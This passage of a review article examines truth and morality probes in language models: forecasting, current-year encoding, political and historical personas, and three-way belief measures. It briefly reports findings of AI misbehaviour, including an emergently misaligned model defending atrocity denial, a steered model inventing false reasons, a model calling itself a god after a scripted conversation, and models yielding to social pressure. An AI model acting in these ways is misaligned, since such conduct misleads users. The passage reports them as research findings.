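These results show that the activations contain useful information about whether a forecast will succeed, but not that a truth probe would detect it. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on the outcomes of forecasts, much as the correctness probes for ordinary facts were trained on right and wrong answers. A truth direction learned from statements about the locations of cities uses neither kind of data.

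### Elections and number series

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate how people vote. For each party, they trained a linear probe to recognise statements of that party's positions, then looked for model components that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They gave seven models descriptions of voters, including age, education, income and views on immigration, and measured how strongly each description activated those components. They turned the activations into estimates of voting patterns and compared these estimates with surveys from six national elections.

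The estimates were often closer to the surveys than the models' output probabilities were, though the benefit varied by country, model and type of voter. But these probes detect associations between a description and a party, so their scores don't indicate whether a statement is true or false. "Forecasting" is also a loose term here, because four of the six elections took place between 2019 and 2021. The training data of Llama 3.1, one of the models, runs to December 2023, so only the British and American elections of 2024 were in the future for that model.

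A calibrated forecast needs an estimate of uncertainty as well as a best guess, and work on number series suggests that a model's activations contain both. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and sampled its prediction of the next number 100 times. They trained probes to estimate the spread of those samples from activations recorded before the model wrote anything. On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples.

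The probes estimate the model's own prediction, not the real next number, so a 90% interval that contains 90% of the model's samples could still miss the real number most of the time if the model forecasts badly. The probes were also less well calibrated on unfamiliar data. On real-world series, such as numbers of births and air passengers, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when the training data included other series from the same datasets. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% when the training data contained only artificial series. All of these tests kept the same task, predicting the next number. Applying a truth probe trained on statements about the location of Riga to statements about next winter's weather is a much bigger change.

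### Do models mark a claim as future?

A probe might give unusual scores to future claims just because it detects that they are about the future. Models do contain information about whether a claim is about the future, but it doesn't seem to be stored in one place.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". Continuing with "was" places the year in the past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. They defined a model's implicit current year as the first year for which present and future verbs together were more probable than past ones. Across 13 models without chat training, it differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. They also simply asked models for the year. The chat-trained versions of OLMo2, an open model family, answered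 2023, which is when their training data ends.

The model's choice of tense and its answer to the direct question agree, but different mechanisms produce them. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction at the last token of the year affects the choice of tense. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about another year changes the verb to match that year. For the direct question, van Adrichem and colleagues found no location that was consistent across wordings.

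They then tried to change the date by adding "The current year is" and a target year to the prompt. When asked for the year, a small OLMo2 model trained on such prompts gave the exact target year in 94.6% of 351 cases. Its implicit year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Results varied among other models, but even the best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, shifted its implicit year correctly for only 53% of the targets.

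A model's answers about the date can conflict with its activations, which complicates any test that includes dates. If an experimenter tells a model with a 2023 cutoff that it is now 2026, and then scores "In 2025 there was a flood in Riga", the model may correctly answer that 2025 is in the past while its activations at "2025" still favour a future-tense verb. A probe could respond to either signal, and only the year the model states reliably changes with the prompt.

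A date in the question can also make a probe appear to detect what a model cannot know. For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 questions, 488 of them about events after the cutoff of Qwen3-1.7B. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer identified the post-cutoff questions with 98.2% accuracy. But classifiers given only the question text reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because nearly every post-cutoff question names a year. Kazei therefore calls the probe's result a "manipulation check", meaning that it confirms the two groups of questions differ but is not evidence about what the model knows.

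The extra three points are also weak evidence. Of the questions labelled post-cutoff, 107 have recorded answer dates before the stated cutoff of September 2024. A probe that detected where the model's knowledge actually ends should disagree with many of these labels, yet this one reproduced nearly all the labels. The mismatch isn't conclusive, because some of the recorded dates are wrong and the model's knowledge may become sparse well before its official cutoff. But Kazei also suspects that the probe partly detects what kind of person, company or event a question is about.

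Qwen3-1.7B answered 95 of the 488 post-cutoff questions correctly, declined 147 and got 246 wrong, so "post-cutoff" does not mean "unknown to the model". A probe on its activations separated the declined questions from the wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than prediction from the text did.

That probe mostly detects how the answer is about to begin. Its direction corresponds to the word "As", and the model's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei pushed the activations along this direction, nearly all of the wrong answers switched to a refusal-like opening, but only 30% became refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Refusal rates also vary between models. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with about 37% for Qwen. A probe trained on refusals to detect unknowable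 questions would therefore label very different shares of these questions unknowable in the two models.

A three-way probe trained on future events could reach high accuracy on its "neither" label by reading years, verb tenses or an upcoming refusal. To rule out dates and tenses, an experimenter would need future claims that are already settled and past claims that the model doesn't know:

| | Settled and easy | Unknown to the model |
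|---|---|---|
| Past | January 1930 had 31 days. | It snowed in Riga on 1 January 1930. |
| Future | January 2030 will have 31 days. | It will snow in Riga on 1 January 2030. |

A probe that detects dates or tenses would label both future claims "neither", including the one about the length of January. A probe that detects missing knowledge would give that label to both claims about snow, since few models will have learned the weather on one particular day in 1930. If the probe gave the label only to the claim about snow in 2030, it might be detecting that the outcome is still undecided. The experimenter would also have to vary the subject, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect the word "snow".

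## Disputed factual and moral claims

A disputed claim may be possible to settle today, or the evidence may have settled it long ago, unlike a claim about next winter's weather. People call claims disputed for at least three reasons, and a good probe should treat each kind of claim differently.

Some claims have strong evidence on one side but still divide the public. "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is one, and a probe that measures truth should give it a low score regardless of who says it.

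Experts who know the same evidence disagree on other questions, such as the effect of a minimum wage. A calibrated score for a claim about these questions would be somewhere in the middle.

Philosophers also disagree about what could make a moral claim true. Moral realists think "Eating meat is wrong" is true or false regardless of who says it. Relativists think its truth depends on the standards of a speaker or a society. Expressivists think the sentence mainly expresses disapproval, and many of them conclude that it is neither true nor false. Error theorists think it is meant to state a moral fact, but is false because there are no moral facts. If a probe's score for this sentence changes with the speaker, a realist would call the probe faulty, while a relativist could call it correct.

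### Political personas and a fixed probe

The most direct evidence on disputed claims comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who trained truth probes and morality probes. For the truth probes, GPT-5-mini wrote 9,192 statements based on Wikipedia articles about uncontroversial subjects. Each true statement was paired with a false version that differed by a small edit, such as changing the genre of *2001: A Space Odyssey* to romantic comedy. The morality data contained 8,000 first-person actions, also in pairs. In one pair, a worker either truthfully tells a supervisor that they are sick or pretends to be sick to avoid a shift.

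They trained three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, always without a persona:

- A linear probe uses the whole activation.
- A sparse-autoencoder probe uses only eight features.
- A word probe combines the model's representations of chosen words, such as "accurate" and "incorrect", which leaves it less room to learn a shortcut from the training sentences.

They then applied the same probes to 360 disputed statements on 12 topics, including climate change and COVID-19, and to 300 disputed actions on 30 topics, including abortion and gun ownership. These items came in opposing pairs, one that liberals would be expected to endorse and one that conservatives would. They set the persona with a single instruction, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican."

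On ordinary items without a persona, the truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate and the morality probes about 99%. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

For disputed factual claims on the liberal side, the liberal persona raised the linear probe's median from 86% to 98% and the sparse-autoencoder probe's from 68% to 75%. Under the conservative persona, all three medians fell well below 50%.

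Moral scores reversed even more clearly. For actions on the conservative side, the median value for "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative persona.

The reversal was less complete for conservative factual claims. All three probes scored these claims higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but scored many of them as false under both. Similarly, Llama's answers rarely denied climate change, even under the conservative persona.

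Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the linear and word probes. The only statistically significant difference in the unexpected direction was for the linear truth probe on Gemma 3 4B with conservative claims. The persona's effect was close to zero in early layers and appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the models.

One weakness is that nobody labelled the disputed claims true or false. GPT-5-mini predicted which side would endorse each claim, so the results show how far the scores move but not which scores are right.

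### Why the verdict can reverse

The probe's weights and offset are the same under every persona. The activation changes because the persona instruction comes before the claim and affects the model's computation at every later token.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first measures how strongly the model's stored knowledge supports the claim, and the second how strongly the current speaker would agree with it. For ordinary facts, the entries are (2, 2) if the claim is true and (−2, −2) if it is false. A mean-difference probe trained on these facts gives both entries the same weight, so let the score be their sum. With invented numbers for three claims, the converted scores would be:

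| Claim | Liberal persona | No persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 2 + 2 → 0.98 | 2 + 2 → 0.98 | 2 + 2 → 0.98 |
| A liberal claim with weak stored support | 0.5 + 2 → 0.92 | 0.5 + 1 → 0.82 | 0.5 − 2 → 0.18 |
| Climate change is a hoax | −3 − 2 → 0.01 | −3 − 1 → 0.02 | −3 + 2 → 0.27 |

This simple probe reproduces the main results. Liberals and conservatives agree about Riga, so accuracy on ordinary facts doesn't change. The probe's classification of the weakly supported claim flips, while its score for the climate claim shifts but still classifies the claim as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in probes trained only on cases where the true answer matches the answer that the task calls for.

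Kozlowski and colleagues also found that personas change much more than the truth scores. They placed 9,493 common words on two scales, from liberal to conservative and from good to bad. Without a persona, the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and under the conservative persona this relationship reversed (0.79 between "conservative" and "good"). The differences between personas resembled those between two simple word models, one trained on liberal text and the other on conservative text. But the researchers recalculated the scales for each persona, so these results do not directly explain why a fixed truth probe reverses.

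Where the probe reads the activation may also matter. Kozlowski and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds. The activation there probably contains information about the model's upcoming answer, which would nearly always have agreed with the truth on the probe's training examples.

### Playing people from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a much smaller effect. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, they compared two sets of false statements. People of the period believed the first set (for example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") but already knew that the second was false.

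A system prompt was enough to make the model identify as the character every time. If the truth score followed the character's opinions, the old beliefs should have risen. At layer 30, their scores fell, though by less than the others:

| Statements | Change in score with the persona prompt |
|---|---|
| True today and accepted at the time | −1.61 |
| False today but believed at the time | −0.91 |
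| False today and known to be false at the time | −1.88 |

The researchers call the difference between the bottom two rows "protection". It was positive for all 15 characters, but the prompt did not move the scores of the old beliefs into the range of true statements. It also did not specifically lower the scores of modern truths that the characters would have rejected.

Some of the protection also came from having more text in the prompt. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the persona instruction with 32 questions and answers about the character's life, and the gap was 0.88. It was 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and about 0.33 with general encyclopedia facts. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts from the character's own life produced a positive gap.

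The study's second probe, which separates the old beliefs from the statements that people already knew were false, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The model can therefore represent "people in 1882 believed this" separately from "this is true", but this is weaker evidence about whether the truth score tracks the current speaker. Both sets of statements were false, so the truth direction would not have helped the probe separate them. The probe's labels also describe what people once believed, which a model could represent without writing as one of those people.

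The two persona studies are compatible if a prompt changes the score mainly when the model's stored knowledge is weak or mixed. The instructions for writing the historical statements excluded anything still debatable today, so the model had good evidence against every old belief. In Kozlowski and colleagues' study, too, ordinary facts kept their scores, and some claims that contradict strong evidence still scored as false.

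The studies also differ in method, because the historical study read the activation at the end of the statement rather than immediately before a response. Moving the statement from the user's turn to the model's own turn made no significant difference, but that comparison did not test the position where the model starts its answer. Researchers could find out which difference matters by testing both reading positions on both sets of claims in the same model.

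### Evidence, irrelevant text and conversations

A change in score is reasonable when the context contains evidence. Schouten and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with school science questions. For example, one question asks when New York's days are shortest, and the premise "December is during the winter for New York" supports one answer and contradicts another.

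A logistic regression probe trained on Llama 2-7b without any premises gave answers an average score of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The probe also responded to premises that gave no evidence. Replacing the letters of the premises with random characters moved the score by about as much on average as the real premises did, and unrelated premises had 90% of the real effect. Training the probe with premises present reduced these errors to between 50% and 60% of the real effect.

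Meaningless text can also change a probe's score, so an experimenter cannot treat every change in score as a change of belief. This objection is weaker against the political persona study, because its two instructions are almost identical and random disturbance probably would not move the scores of liberal and conservative claims in opposite directions.

Context can also rotate the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, prompted four models to support or refute statements, with and without background text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the incorrect response from the activation for the correct one. The resulting directions with and without context were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never identical. For political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the angle between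 them grew again in the later layers of three models. Background text rotated the direction more when it contradicted the model's stored knowledge than when it agreed with it. However, the prompts specified which side to take, so these directions may partly represent preparation to agree or disagree.

Conversations can reverse the scores completely. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Their measure was a margin:

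margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scored 2 and the other answer scored −1.5, that question would add 3.5 to the margin. A negative total means the probe gives the wrong answers higher scores overall.

In Lampinen and colleagues' first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. The margins of the factuality probe and a similar ethics probe both became negative. These probes might have tracked whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new factuality probe on normal and opposite-day examples together, which required it to identify the factual answer in both.

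The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, Gemma was given a script written by someone else as its own past replies, in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Reading this script was enough to make the probe's margin negative for questions about chakras, while the margin for basic science stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

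Two other results suggest that the role matters more than the content. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. They tested only a few conversations, and their labels count denying consciousness as the factual answer, although whether a model is conscious is disputed. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this labelling problem.

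### What a moral probe detects

A "moral probe" can measure different things, depending on its training data. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained probes to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones. A sentence about betrayal and one about loyalty would both count as moral, so a high score does not indicate whether the conduct was right. Similarly, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for different moral concerns. Kozlowski and colleagues trained their probes on acceptable and unacceptable actions, so their scores come closer to a moral verdict.

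Even those probes may detect something broader than morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed on a moral standard or on another kind of standard, such as prudence, manners, taste or good reasoning. They copied a head's output from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

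In all 14 models, the heads that affected moral verdicts also affected the other verdicts. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs (a ratio of 1.00). When it did not, their share was smaller on moral pairs (0.90). The models therefore seem to use largely the same components to produce verdicts on a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

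Liga and colleagues found that the models also represent which kind of standard is at stake, but they did not test morality probes. A morality probe could use that information, but it would probably not learn to if its training data contained only moral examples. Testing it on rude or unwise actions that harm nobody else would show whether it detects immorality or badness in general.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that "good" and "true" share a direction. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They took the direction along which the activations varied most as the value direction, and positions along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. They then had the model judge statements about alphabetical order. Positions along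 the value direction and a separate truth direction correlated at 0.995.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if true and false statements form two well-separated groups, their positions along any two directions that separate the groups will be highly correlated. The intervention is better evidence. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations along the value direction, the model changed its factual answers and invented reasons for them. For instance, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues interpret the direction as a mixture of approval and assent, meaning what the model accepts while making a judgment. This differs from the historical label, which marks what people in 1882 believed, so the two results are compatible.

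Models may also have less settled views on moral questions than on factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how nine models changed their answers under social pressure. On factual questions, the models followed 40.2% of nudges towards the benchmark's answer and 31.8% of nudges away from it. On moral questions, the rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. A model with weak moral commitments would behave this way, and its probe scores on moral claims might also shift easily when it adopts a persona. But the benchmark's answers to some moral questions may be open to dispute, which would also narrow the gap between the two rates.

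### Speaker, leaning or belief

Whether the simulated speaker would endorse a claim best explains the reversals. This fits the opposite effects of the two political personas, the swings during the argument about consciousness and the small effect of the story. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the historical beliefs and some conservative factual claims kept low scores even when the speaker would have endorsed them. The model's stored knowledge seems to limit how much a role can change the score.

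Another possibility is that the score reflects the model's own political leaning. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 8B tended to endorse liberal positions, and the probes classified most liberal claims as true. Training for truthfulness could create such a link between truth and political leaning. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and found that the reward models were generally left-leaning.

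The 86% median does not show that the model has a political leaning, because some of the liberal claims concern subjects such as climate change, where the evidence is strong and a high score may be correct. To test for a leaning, researchers would need to compare liberal and conservative claims that are equally well supported. A fixed leaning also could not explain why the scores reverse when the model is given a persona. The model's default behaviour as an assistant may be another role, in which case its "own" leaning would be what the assistant endorses.

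The third reading is that context changes what the model believes. An instruction to respond as a Republican contains no evidence about voter fraud, so it gives the model no good reason to change its credence. If its belief did change anyway, the model should defend the new belief when challenged and use it in later reasoning.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trains Llama 3.3 70B in three ways and runs both tests on the resulting versions. Ordinary persona training used 300 answers written in character. A longer method, Open Character Training, also taught the character's values and had the model describe itself in character. The third version had emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, leads to harmful behaviour on many subjects. In the table, 0 on the truth scale is the average false statement and 1 is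 the average true one.

| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows use different false claims. For the misaligned model, the rise applies to claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two columns cover 13 categories. Even so, the table shows that a model can speak fluently in character without much commitment to what it says. The truth score and the behaviour also do not always move together, since the model with Open Character Training defended its claims most often but its score rose less than the misaligned model's.

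Training can also produce a more consistent change. *Social Priors* (2026) describes versions of Qwen3-32B that researchers trained on rival accounts of the world. A truth direction taken from the original model and kept fixed still separated ordinary true and false statements in all 15 trained models, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. When the researchers negated the claims, the scores for a model's own world fell and those for the rival worlds rose, in all 12 cases they could test. A probe that responded only to familiar topics would not show this reversal. The result fits a change of belief better than the persona results do, although a model that had learned a permanent role might produce the same result.

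### Questions that divide experts

None of these experiments shows how a probe scores claims that divide experts evenly. The political claims are mostly public controversies, and the historical study deliberately left out debatable claims. Two studies include suitable questions but look only at what models answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) draws on debate topics, yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence online and a set of "unsolved problems". *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) uses 30 statements that 535 people had already rated. The statements concern scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is. No published study appears to have applied a truth probe to questions of this kind.

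An experimenter could score each disputed claim without a persona, then with an expert from each camp as the speaker. The scores would stay near 0.5 throughout if they reflected a sensible credence, but would confidently favor the same side under every speaker if they reflected a fixed leaning.

The test would also need claims on similar topics that the public disputes but experts do not. If those claims also scored near 0.5, the probe might be detecting that people argue about a subject, regardless of the evidence.

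## Whether the third value behaves like suspended belief

A three-way probe classifies each claim as true, false or neither. An experimenter can read these outputs as the model's belief, disbelief or suspended judgement about the claim only if "neither" behaves like suspended judgement. Suspending judgement on a claim is different from being half sure of it and from having no view on it.

### Half sure, undecided, or no attitude

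Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads, and excellent grounds for it. An economist who has read the conflicting studies on the minimum wage might have a credence of 0.6 that raising it reduces employment and still decline to take a side. Someone who has never heard of Norminsk or Jamoates has no attitude to the claim that one is in the other.

Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgement involves an attitude of indecision, not just a lack of belief. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement, because they couldn't grasp the question. Thinking about a question isn't enough either. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One realises that he has no evidence and suspends judgement.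 The other starts to think, but a plumber interrupts and he forgets the question, so he neither forms a belief nor suspends judgement. On Friedman's account, someone can suspend judgement while leaning towards one answer.

On a rival view, belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspension is anything in between. Friedman has argued elsewhere that a person's credence must sometimes be 0 when suspending is still permissible. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that this argument mixes up two notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence.

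The dispute affects what a third class could add. A calibrated two-way probe could already express suspension as a middling score on the credence view, whereas on Friedman's view the third class would have a separate state to detect. A three-way probe can at least distinguish the coin claim from the Norminsk claim, because it gives each claim three probabilities that add up to 1. The coin claim could get 0.5 for "true", 0.5 for "false" and 0 for "neither", while the Norminsk claim could get 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. A two-way probe might give both claims 0.5.

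### Four standards for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the probe's output is mostly right on claims where the model should have true beliefs. This criterion is hard to apply to undetermined claims, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude "humans have free will", "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and predictions about 2050 from accuracy tests. They suggest testing calibration with claims that no model could have grounds to believe, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." They also considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness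 is too hard to test. This leaves a gap for undetermined claims, because a credence in a claim with no known answer can only be judged by whether it is reasonable.

**Coherence** means that the outputs obey logic or the rules of probability, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. As with the consistency checks on forecasts, researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. But passing the test is weak evidence of belief, because many other properties are also coherent, such as being true and easy to verify.

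Friedman assumes that anyone who suspends judgement on a claim also suspends judgement on its negation. If the third value behaves like suspended belief, "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and "Norminsk is not in Jamoates" should therefore also get similar "neither" scores. Similar scores would be weak evidence of suspension if the training data already labelled both forms "neither".

**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the activations works across subjects. It matters a lot for scores on undetermined claims. If a researcher can check a probe only on settled facts about cities, trusting its scores on economics means assuming that the model represents both subjects in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for affirmative and negated statements about cities.

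**Use** means the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation was probably functioning as a belief. To test for suspended belief, researchers could push the activation towards "neither" and check whether the model hedges, for example by recommending a raincoat as well as an umbrella.

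Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards, using linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, and probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, was only moderate. This weakness matters most for claims without an answer key, because coherence is the easiest of the four standards to check on them.

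### Reading beliefs from three probabilities

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief should also survive new information. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured whether it does in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They studied 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using true, false and synthetic statements about cities, medicine and word definitions. For each model and subject, they trained a probe to distinguish the three kinds of statement, then calibrated it.

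The class with the highest probability determines the model's attitude to a statement. "True" counts as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspension. A model therefore has a false belief if the probe classifies a false statement as true.

Dies and colleagues then set a belief threshold, *t*, below which a belief no longer counts as held. It is the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe classifies as true. If a model had only three beliefs, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.88 and 0.46, *t* would be 0.46.

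With three classes, the winning probability can be as low as about a third. The thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. The lowest was for Mistral 7B on medicine, where the probe gave one of the "beliefs" a 0.643 probability of being false or neither. Most people would hesitate to call that a belief. The weakest belief also sets the threshold for all the others.

### The stability of a belief

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a belief is stable if its probability stays above the threshold whichever other claim one assumes, as long as one does not disbelieve that claim. A single exception makes the belief unstable. Dies and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing rule with a fraction:

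stability of *P* = number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t* / number of claims *x*

Here *P* is a belief, and *x* stands for each other claim that the model believes or suspends judgement on. To estimate the probability of *P* given *x*, they feed the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." and apply another three-way probe trained on sentences of this form. Each training sentence has the same label as *P* if *x* is labelled "true" or "neither". If *x* is labelled "false", the sentence is labelled "neither".

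Suppose *t* is 0.50 and the belief is "Surat is in India". With invented scores for five claims:

| *x* | "True" probability of "Given *x*, Surat is in India" | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.93 | Yes |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.88 | Yes |
| Lima is not in Chad | 0.67 | Yes |
| Ombrelitz is in Latvia | 0.50 | No |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.41 | No |

The belief survives three of the five, so its stability is 0.6. The real calculations are much larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe found 629 beliefs about cities and 584 suspended claims, which gave 762,348 pairs to score.

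Dies and colleagues averaged stability over each model's beliefs. The median across models was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for word definitions. Larger models were not consistently more stable. An easier threshold does not explain the higher stability for cities, because 11 of the 12 models had their highest threshold there.

A belief's probability explained only part of the variation in its stability, typically between 39% and 47% depending on the subject. Models also tended to agree on which beliefs were more or less stable than their probability predicted. These differences correlated positively in 99.0% of model pairs, although the median correlations were modest, at 0.23 to 0.31. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could come from the statements or the measurement method, which all the models shared.

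Low stability is harder to interpret. The motivating example is a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is fragile because the two claims conflict. But each city appears in only about four statements in the dataset, so nearly every pair of statements concerns two unrelated places. Learning Riga's location would not change a rational thinker's credence about Surat's. When the probability of the Surat claim drops anyway, the extra words have probably disturbed the activation, as unrelated premises did in Schouten and colleagues' tests of two-way probes. The stability score may therefore mostly measure how well the activation withstands unrelated text.

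### Checking three sets of probabilities for coherence

The probabilities for *P*, *x* and "Given *x*, *P*" come from separate measurements, so nothing forces them to fit together. Dies and colleagues prove that they fit exactly when four inequalities hold. Consider this invented pair:

| Claim | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| *x* | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Given *x*, *P* | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

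The inequalities follow from the labelling rule. "Given *x*, *P*" can be true only if *P* is true, and false only if *P* is false, so it can't be more likely than *P* to be true or more likely than *P* to be false. It is "neither" whenever *x* is false, which sets a minimum for its "neither" probability, and otherwise only when *P* is "neither", which sets a maximum.

| Requirement | Invented pair | Result |
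|---|---|---|
| "True" for "Given *x*, *P*" ≤ "true" for *P* | 0.80 ≤ 0.90 | Holds |
| "False" for "Given *x*, *P*" ≤ "false" for *P* | 0.08 ≤ 0.06 | Fails |
| "False" for *x* ≤ "neither" for "Given *x*, *P*" | 0.10 ≤ 0.12 | Holds |
| "Neither" for "Given *x*, *P*" ≤ "neither" for *P* + "false" for *x* | 0.12 ≤ 0.14 | Holds |

This pair is slightly incoherent. Changing both "false" probabilities in the failed row to 0.07, and adjusting the other probabilities for those two claims by 0.005 each, would make it coherent. The distance from coherence is the root-mean-square of the changes across all nine numbers, which is about 0.006 here.

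In the real data, at most 0.21% of pairs for any model and subject met all four requirements for exact coherence. But the median distances were small, at 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicine and 0.062 for word definitions, so Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as approximately coherent.

That description is fair as an average, but averaging over nine numbers can make a large failure look small. For Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model on word definitions, 94% of pairs broke the last requirement in the table, exceeding the limit by 0.32 on average. In these pairs, putting a belief into a "Given" sentence moved far more probability to "neither" than the rule allows. Dies and colleagues suggest two reasons. The limit is often close to zero because the probe is confident about both claims, and the model reads *x* before *P*, so *x* can affect how it represents the rest of the sentence.

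The test also checks only one pair at a time, so even if every pair were coherent, the model's probabilities might not fit into a single coherent set of beliefs.

### Beliefs under challenge

If stability measures something about belief, it should help predict behaviour. To test this, Dies and colleagues matched beliefs with almost the same "true" probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its original answer.

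Their measure of movement is the average size of the three changes. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, then to 0.90, then to 0.80, the changes would be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, and the movement would be 0.083. Rises and falls both count, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the model gave in.

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), so the direction is fairly consistent. The effects were mostly small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026. The evidence for any particular model is often weak, since only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, while 24 included zero and one was entirely below it.

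More importantly, this experiment doesn't test suspension. It included only statements the probe classified as true, and the model could answer only "true" or "false". A test of suspension would challenge the model on claims the probe classified as "neither" and let it decline to choose.

### Unfamiliar names and withheld judgement

The "neither" class learned from claims such as "Norminsk is in Jamoates", so calling its output suspension assumes that a model withholds judgement whenever it meets strange names. As the experiments with invented and fictional entities showed, a probe trained this way may simply detect that the names are unfamiliar. The two readings make different predictions:

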